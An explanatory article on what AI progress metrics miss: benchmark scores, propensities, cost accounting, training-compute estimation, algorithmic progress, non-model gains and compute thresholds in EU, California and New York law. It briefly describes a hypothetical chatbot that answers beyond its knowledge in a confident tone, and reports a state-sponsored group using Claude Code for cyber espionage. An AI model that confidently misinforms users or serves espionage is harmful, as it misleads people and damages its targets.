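# What AI progress metrics miss: training compute, benchmark scores, and the measurement of safety and social impact

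## What AI progress metrics are and what they are asked to show

AI progress metrics are numbers that people use to track how artificial intelligence changes over time. Most measure either inputs or outputs. Input metrics count the money, staff and, above all, training compute that go into building a system. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. Output metrics measure the results. The best known are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand questions marked by percentage correct. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) makes the same division, with computing capacity and labour as inputs and papers, patents and benchmark results as outputs.

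Many people rely on these numbers for different purposes. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) lists researchers, engineers, decision-makers, operators and regulators, along with journalists, who repeat leaderboard positions when they report on the state of the field. Forecasters extend the curves, with some reason, since Brundage (2015) noted in *Modeling Progress in AI* that quantitative technology forecasts have generally done better than qualitative ones. Investors look for signs of which techniques work. Lawmakers have used compute directly. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, as *AI Act Documents* notes.

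Hardly any of these people care about FLOP or percentages for their own sake. They want to know what a system will do to jobs, security or a company's profits, and they use the number as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure. This is reasonable in principle. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises the case for proxies that the economist Susan Athey made at a 2019 workshop at Stanford. A researcher who wants to know whether a school programme raises earnings cannot wait ten years for the pupils to grow up, so an early measure that predicts later earnings is very useful. Athey also warned that organisations sometimes choose the wrong target, and that pushing up a short-term measure can work against the long-term outcome.

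Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop measuring well once people are rewarded for improving it. In AI, the reward is a place at the top of a leaderboard. Participants at the Stanford workshop complained that researchers can fit a method so closely to one metric that the score rises without real progress on the task. One of them, Mohsen Bayati, suggested that the mismatch between good scores and real-world constraints was a major reason hospitals had not widely adopted many biomedical informatics methods, despite promising publications. These are experts' firsthand observations rather than measured effects.

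### From computing power to effects on people

Several steps separate a compute figure from an effect on people's lives. Compute helps produce capability, which is what a system can do with the best setup and prompting. Developers then build the model into a product with tools, instructions and limits. How the product behaves and how people use it shape its effects. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) describes a similar chain for harms, from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and then a wider impact. In its example, a criminal uses a new model to write targeted phishing emails (use), gets into an arms manufacturer's files (initial harm) and sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon (impact).

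Each step can fail even when the others hold. The budget needed to reach a given capability can change quickly. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, so a budget that had once identified a leading model no longer did. A capable model also may not lead to a useful product. Brundage pointed out that if one system handles language well and another handles images well, it does not follow that anyone can combine the two to automate a job that needs both. Harm also depends on the target's defenses. A company that trains its staff to spot phishing and lets few of them open sensitive files will suffer less than one that does neither, even if the same model is used against both in the same way.

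The same capability can produce different test scores. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers failed to draw the capability out. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results depend so heavily on the examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

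A propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Suppose two chatbots that answer medical questions, one cautious and one overconfident, both score 90% on the same benchmark. When a question is beyond it, the cautious chatbot says nine times out of ten that it does not know, while the overconfident one always gives a wrong answer in a confident tone. Both responses get zero marks, so the scores are equal. If everyday questions are about as hard as the test, the overconfident chatbot misleads its users on 10% of questions and the cautious one on 1%.

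If the cautious chatbot receives a million questions a day and the overconfident one receives 10,000, the cautious chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a day and the overconfident one gives 1,000. The better-behaved product misleads ten times as many people because it has far greater exposure. Exposure covers who uses a system, how often and in what settings, and so how many people its failures can reach. The overconfident chatbot could still do more harm if, for instance, nurses were using it to check doses. Neither the benchmark score nor the compute used to train each model measures exposure.

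Real experiments support the part of this story that concerns propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard statistical model of test results, in which the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More capability always helps. Propensities are different, because both too little and too much can cause failure. Offer a system $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that shuns risk picks badly and so does a reckless one. The researchers therefore give each task a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves:

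P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)).

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity and A scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only inside the band. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve disappears and the formula reduces to the ordinary capability model.

The team used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, different propensities led to predictable differences in performance, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. However, the team induced these propensities, and it deliberately made its own test questions easy so that ability would not affect the results. In a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and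 colleagues (2026) report that taking account of the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge improved predictions on benchmarks where half the questions have no answer in the text supplied, but they stress that a given propensity can be irrelevant to other tasks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code already requires developers to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to make things up.

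### The case for counting costs

In *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018) made an early and full case that headline scores leave too much out. The field judged progress by performance measures such as game scores, error rates and accuracy. They argued that performance does not correspond exactly to social value or scientific progress, and that researchers who chase it neglect other goals such as efficiency and generality. They also described Goodhart's law without naming it. Once a benchmark becomes the target, researchers have an incentive to specialise their systems for it at the expense of everything else.

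Their remedy begins with a list of eight resources that an AI system may need. The examples below come from a 2022 revision, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, which adds model size and energy use to the list.

| Resource | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | A self-driving car needs live traffic information |
| Knowledge | A spam filter needs to know how costly each kind of mistake is to the user |
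| Software | A planning program depends on a complex set of libraries |
| Hardware | A drone may need a 3D radar instead of a camera |
| Human intervention | Someone has to recalibrate or watch over a robot |
| Computation | A simple classifier compares each new case with all the old ones |
| Network | Delivery drones need a constant connection |
| Calendar time | A digital assistant needs weeks of data to find a pattern |

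A utility function then turns performance and resources into a single value for a particular user:

U(ψ, r) = B(ψ) − Σ C_x(r_x).

Here ψ is performance and B(ψ) is the benefit it brings. Each r_x is the amount of one resource, and C_x is what that amount costs this user. Subtraction is the simple case, and the function can combine the terms in other ways. For a firm, U might be expected profit adjusted for risk. The same invention can have a high U for one user and a U near zero for another. A large technology company may gain a lot from a modest speed-up that needs far more computing, while a start-up or a lone researcher gets little from it.

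The resources a system needs also depend on how many people use it. Some early speech recognisers needed one round of general training and then hours of adjustment for every user. As the number of users grows, the initial training is shared among more people, and the average resources needed per user come to depend almost entirely on the adjustment. It can therefore be worth using more resources at the start to build a system that works for everybody. A benchmark that tests the finished recogniser once does not measure the adjustment each user needs.

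Other burdens fall on people who never agreed to them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of automated call centres, which save a company wages while customers lose time and patience. They also mention privacy, environmental damage and the loss of skills among people who come to depend on a device.

Since users differ, there is often no single U to maximise. The paper proposes a more general test, which is whether an advance expands the Pareto front. A system is on the front if no other system does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Suppose that one design misreads 1% of handwritten digits and draws 10 watts, and another misreads 2% and draws 1 watt. Both are on the front, because each wins on one dimension. A design with 2% error at 5 watts is not, because the second design has the same error rate and uses less power. If a new design reaches 2% error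 at half a watt, the front moves outward, but an accuracy leaderboard would have no new record. The paper plots results from 22 papers on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, by error rate and power consumption. Most designs were off the front. The exceptions included some chips built specifically for efficiency.

The approach is sound, but its results depend on the quality of the accounts it draws on. The paper applies it to DeepMind's Go programs, comparing playing strength, computing and reliance on human players. The front consisted of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero in 2018, and of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the 2022 revision. The revision also leaves out the computing that went into the games the programs played against themselves, because some of DeepMind's papers were unclear about it. This understates the computing used for AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from such games.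 AlphaZero, which plays chess and shogi as well as Go, was not on the front. The paper still describes it as a breakthrough because of its generality, which the plot did not include and which, according to the paper, nobody yet knows how best to measure.

They called for "more and better measurement" rather than an end to benchmarks, with competitions that reward using fewer resources as well as setting records, and papers that report how results change as resources change. The 2022 revision concedes that researchers and reviewers may see the extra figures as a burden, but notes that fairness was also neglected a few years earlier and now has a wide range of technical metrics. Missing data may be the harder problem. For the voice assistants Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant, the companies' documentation did not directly provide any of the listed figures, including performance.

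Later work supports the concern with cost. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, but the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen because newer models are larger and reason for longer. On some benchmarks, a significant part of the apparent progress comes from using more expensive models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also uses the Pareto framing and recommends equal credit for those who reach the same performance with less computing.

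Cost is still only part of what people want to know. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chose to concentrate on costs to future developers. They named the burdens on outsiders but did not quantify them, and their utility function has no separate term for propensity, although a performance measure with several components could include one. The Stanford workshop, which brought together more than 150 experts, was broader in scope. From over 40 presentations, Mishra and colleagues drew six open problems: how to define AI, what contributes to technical progress, how to use publication data, and how to measure economic impact, societal impact and the risks of systems in use. Only one of the six is chiefly about test performance, and three concern what happens after release.

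Workshop participants also found weaknesses in spending as a metric. Dan Rock of MIT observed that AI has high fixed costs and low marginal costs, so the sum invested may not reflect the value produced. Researchers were counting job advertisements and mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls to see who was using AI, but these are proxies too. Economist Erik Brynjolfsson stressed that firms need a long time to change how they work before their productivity rises, so productivity figures may hardly move even when current spending is measured accurately.

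## Training compute: how it is counted and what it predicts

Many developers do not publish the training compute of their models, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, describes two main ways to do so on its methods page, *Estimation*. Analysts can count the operations that a model's size and training data require, or they can work from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

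### Two ways to estimate compute

To count the operations, start with the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about two FLOP per parameter. Training also has to work out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the prediction. The total comes to six FLOP per parameter per token:

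C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

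This matches the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula also works for older models. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should include only those active parameters. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for any one token, training it takes about as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 40 billion.

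The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C ≈ chips × top speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. It is usually 30–50% in large runs, because memory and network connections slow the chips down. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. The chip's top speed is 125 trillion operations per second, so at 30% utilisation the training used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For Llama 3.1, Meta reports using up to 16,384 H100 chips, each doing about 400 trillion operations per second, which is 41% utilisation. At that pace, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 67 days without interruptions.

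Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves a guess about utilisation. Nine times out of ten, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of an estimate it grades "confident", a factor of 10 of one it grades "likely" and a factor of 31 of one it grades "speculative". For a speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP, that range runs from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reporting about the model's hardware and training time.

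When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using those estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular, and Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude them from such studies.

According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, the usual figure covers only the final version of a system, not failed runs or the experiments that led to it. Checking a developer's own figure is even harder. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report on the EU's AI Act, suggest comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

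### What scaling laws predict

The case for counting compute depends on scaling laws, formulas that relate the size of a training run to its result, usually the model's loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.3. Researchers average this over a large amount of text that the model has not seen.

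Meta's work on Llama 3.1 is a good example of how developers use scaling laws. The team first trained many small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each budget it tried several sizes, since a developer can spend the same compute on a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Loss was lowest somewhere in between. The team then fitted a curve to the best number of tokens at each budget:

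D*(C) = A × C^α.

The exponent α was 0.53, so with ten times the compute, the optimal number of tokens is about 3.4 times as large and the optimal number of parameters about three times as large. Extended to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the curve suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta later built.

Most people care little about loss, however, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that existing scaling laws typically predict only loss rather than results on specific benchmarks. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and so little of that text is about chemistry that a model could get much better at chemistry while its average loss hardly changed.

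Meta dealt with this by forecasting in two steps. It first related training compute to the probability a model assigned to the right answers on a benchmark, using only its small models. It then related that probability to the percentage of correct answers, adding data from its older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's score, even though it extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute.

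Meta's prediction is impressive and is the best argument for treating compute as a measure of capability. But Meta was predicting the score of its own model, with its own data and methods, on a benchmark it had chosen in advance. Epoch AI finds that compute predicts scores less well when models differ in design, data or training, although compute and scores remain correlated.

Benchmark scores also depend on how a developer uses the compute. Meta trained its smaller Llama models for much longer than the scaling law recommends, because a small model trained on a lot of text takes little compute to run and performs well for its size. In an experiment, Meta also gave its 8-billion-parameter model a little extra training on the practice questions for two mathematics benchmarks, which improved its performance by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. The same training barely changed the 405-billion-parameter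 model's performance.

Behaviour is even harder to predict from scaling laws. Most of the compute goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Meta points out that a model at this stage does not follow instructions or act as people expect an assistant to. It learns to do so in post-training, which also adds many of its safety measures. The cautious and overconfident medical chatbots described earlier could therefore share a pre-trained model and have almost identical compute figures.

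### How quickly the compute for a given result falls

Even if training compute perfectly predicted capability today, the relationship would change as developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same amount of training compute. The example comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives its writer's own views.

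Researchers express such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach some result and a new one needs C/f, the gain is f. In the best-known estimate, Anson Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of language models and put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or nearly threefold a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced that progress. They replaced modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying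 the separate reductions would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team varied the amount of compute, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew as the models got larger and better. The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it takes as the budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the estimated gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers is 352-fold. A better balance between parameters and data multiplies this by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or roughly 2.1-fold a year. This total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure. The extrapolation is also long, since the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and small errors in the slope for LSTMs could change the exact multipliers.

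If the finding holds, there is no single rate of progress. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP to spend might have gained a factor of 20 over the whole period, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of Moore's law would bring through better chips. The rate depends just as much on the choice of baseline. The same series of modern models improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM grows while its advantage over the Transformer stays at a factor of about two.

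Better data may matter more than better design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, collected a public training recipe and a public body of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold gain. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of data helps large models less than small ones, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that the main design changes help large models more. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

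Some estimates are far higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how quickly the least compute used to reach a given score falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar comparison to check its statistical estimates, but lacks the data to study whether progress depends on scale. The method is easy to understand, but the trend is often based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one result of 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are.

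At the other end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay fixed. *The Price of Progress* estimates about threefold, but bases this on the prices companies charge to run models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cautions against treating the several estimates near three or four as confirmation of one another. It argues that they measure different things, and that running costs have fallen mostly because small models are trained to imitate large ones.

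For each training estimate, the last column below shows how much compute a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today would need in two years if the rate held.

| Source | What it compares | Gain per year | FLOP needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, in small training runs | 1.57× | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach | Methods, at fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 3.9 × 10^24 |
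| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTMs and later designs, at rising budgets | 2.1× | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 10^23 (2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^21) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed to match an earlier score | 60× | 2.8 × 10^21 |

An Epoch AI writer reports that published estimates of progress range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He also accepts a serious criticism of his earlier work, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. Without that assumption, progress might be up to nine times slower.

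These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Someone who wants to know how soon a smaller company can match today's best model needs the catch-up rate, which includes better data and imitation of stronger models, but the evidence for that rate is some of the weakest. It seems safe to say that a fixed amount of compute achieves noticeably more each year, though nobody can yet say precisely how much more.

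### Compute that counts for more, or not at all

In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described three problems with compute metrics, all of which would remain whether progress sped up or slowed down.

Their first concern is that some FLOP improve a model more than others. Reasoning training, a kind of post-training, rewards a model for working through problems at length and reaching correct answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early success. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, scored 48%, and o1 on its "high" setting scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of further pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

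This comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are Epoch AI's guesses. It also combines two changes, since o1 had more training and used more compute to answer each question. Evidence from the Chinese company DeepSeek separates these changes a little better. Its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

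Adding pre-training and post-training compute into one total hides how differently the two can grow. When Epoch AI wrote, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep up that pace for long. If it started at a tenth of the pre-training total, one more tenfold increase would make the two equal, and after that it could grow only as fast as companies' budgets. Returns per FLOP might well be lower by then, too.

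The second problem is that some compute is never counted in the total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher and 10^24 to train a student. The student's official figure is 10^24, although the student could not exist without the teacher's 10^26. But if the teacher's compute were added to each student's figure and the company trained ten students, the same 10^26 would be counted ten times.

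Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, raises the same issue. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, an unusually high share. The developers of Kimi K2 had models build practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI leaves the compute for synthetic data out of its estimates. The usual total also leaves out the compute for building and running graders such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. OpenAI researchers gave a "universal verifier" and reward models part of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

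The third problem is that people use products, which consist of more than a trained model. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model access to files, tools and databases, which makes the model much better at programming. This improvement requires no training compute.

### Gains from outside the model

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, develops this third point. It uses the term "non-model gains" for capability improvements from neither pre-training nor standard post-training, and divides them into inference, systems and asset gains.

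Inference gains come from using more compute when the model runs. A model can think for longer, or try a problem many times and combine the attempts. Researchers used such a method to get Qwen3-4B, which has only about four billion parameters, to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A model trained with modest compute can therefore match a larger one if the user is willing to pay for more compute at inference. This approach has limits, and it worked poorly with earlier models. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind reasoning training, made models much better at using the extra time. Part of the gain from inference compute therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

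Systems gains come from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or teams of models that check each other's work. Most such products do not extend what the best AI can do, but Google's Big Sleep did. It combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a previously unknown security flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system on Claude Code and used it for cyber espionage. Such systems take expertise to design, but they cost little compared with pre-training, and anyone can copy a design once it is public.

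Asset gains come from resources that the developer and its testers lack. A government might connect a model to classified files on software flaws, secret weapons research or a private network for practising cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have. They acknowledge that the gain from secret assets is very hard to estimate because outsiders cannot test them. They have much less evidence for asset gains than for gains from inference and systems. They also expect future gains from robots, models that keep learning after release and the combined effects of very wide use.

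One objection is that the base model still matters most. Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier, and better software could not have made GPT-2 a good hacker. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this, and even argue that better models make complex systems more rewarding to build. But they reply that as cheap and open models improve and methods for enhancing them spread, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability that only a few could reach before, even if the best results still require the best model. They conclude that rules about models should remain but need other rules to complement them.

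The reply is convincing, but it leaves open how large these gains are compared with those from better models. *Position* does not measure this, and its first recommendation is to measure non-model gains better. Without such measurements, an analyst who sees a modest training compute figure cannot tell how capable a determined user could make the model.

### The leading models of 2026, and the case of GPT-5

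Outsiders have little data to put into either formula for the newest models. Epoch AI notes in 2026 that models' training compute is often unknown, and that there is too little public data on post-training to establish a trend. In the same post, it observes that capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suggests better data as the likelier explanation. Estimates for individual 2026 models should carry the widest of the error bands described above unless the developer has disclosed more.

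GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although newer models usually take more. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the trade newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, as it had o1 and o3, rather than on a new, larger base model, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone.

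If that is right, GPT-5 was built on a 2024 model whose pre-training took much less compute than GPT-4.5's. If GPT-4.5 took ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI would have had to use nine times GPT-4o's original compute on post-training for GPT-5 to match GPT-4.5's total. It had little reason to do so while reasoning training was giving such large improvements for little compute. OpenAI has not published the total for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so this remains an inference from secondhand reporting. The reversal may also have been temporary, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since solved its pre-training problems and can scale up pre-training again.

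Compute is still a practical measure because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. Epoch AI expects the developers that use the most compute to keep producing the most capable models, and suggests using compute to choose which models to examine more closely, rather than to predict exactly what they can do. This requires a much looser link between compute and capability, but it can still fail. A threshold between the training compute of GPT-4.5 and that of GPT-5 would have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed its stronger successor.

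## Training compute as a legal threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies extra duties to a model or its developer. The United States set an early one in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. His order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then the European Union and state legislatures had taken up the idea.

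### The lines in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

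The compute threshold can misclassify a model in either direction, and the Act lets the Commission correct both errors. A developer above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what the Commission should consider: the model's parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, test results and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

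Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it is a "large frontier developer". According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Violations can cost large developers up to $1 million each.

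New York's RAISE Act originally used a different test, a double threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The 2025 text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, including its definition of a covered model. Governor Hochul signed the changes on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that New York now uses California's $500 million revenue test and has cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10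 million to $1 million.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Same as California |
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU and California count training compute slightly differently. The EU counts all compute meant to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 10^25 for post-training and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic text, the EU's total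 is 1.1 × 10^26. If California excludes the synthetic text, its total is 9 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold.

California also has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators excluded all models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, to address opponents' concerns. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets out, but only the legislature can adopt them. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)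 acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

### Why lawmakers count compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models to examine more closely, partly because developers can estimate it early. A regulator told of Meta's plan for Llama 3.1 405B when training began would have had about two months' notice. Test results for the finished model are available only after training, and data on its use come after that.

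A compute threshold also spares small developers. An H100 chip doing 400 trillion operations a second, the speed Meta reported, would take about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $140 million, so few universities or start-ups will cross the threshold unknowingly. Reaching the EU's threshold would cost a tenth as much, about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

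Outsiders can in principle check how much compute a developer used, because chips, electricity and running time all leave records. Without those records, even Epoch AI's estimates are sometimes too rough to distinguish a model trained with 10^25 FLOP from one trained with 10^26. Verification therefore depends on whether the law gives inspectors access to the developer's logs and bills.

Supporters propose the compute threshold as a first filter, not as a final judgment of how dangerous a model is. Heim and Koessler want any model above the threshold to face notification requirements, tests and a risk assessment, and they want the results to determine which precautions it needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, from the Institute for Law & AI, also treats compute as a first filter. *The California Report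 on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) opposes relying on compute alone, because that ignores how people use the models, but it accepts this use. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* quotes the report's description of compute as an "initial filter to cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny".

### What the filter misses

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed the following year.

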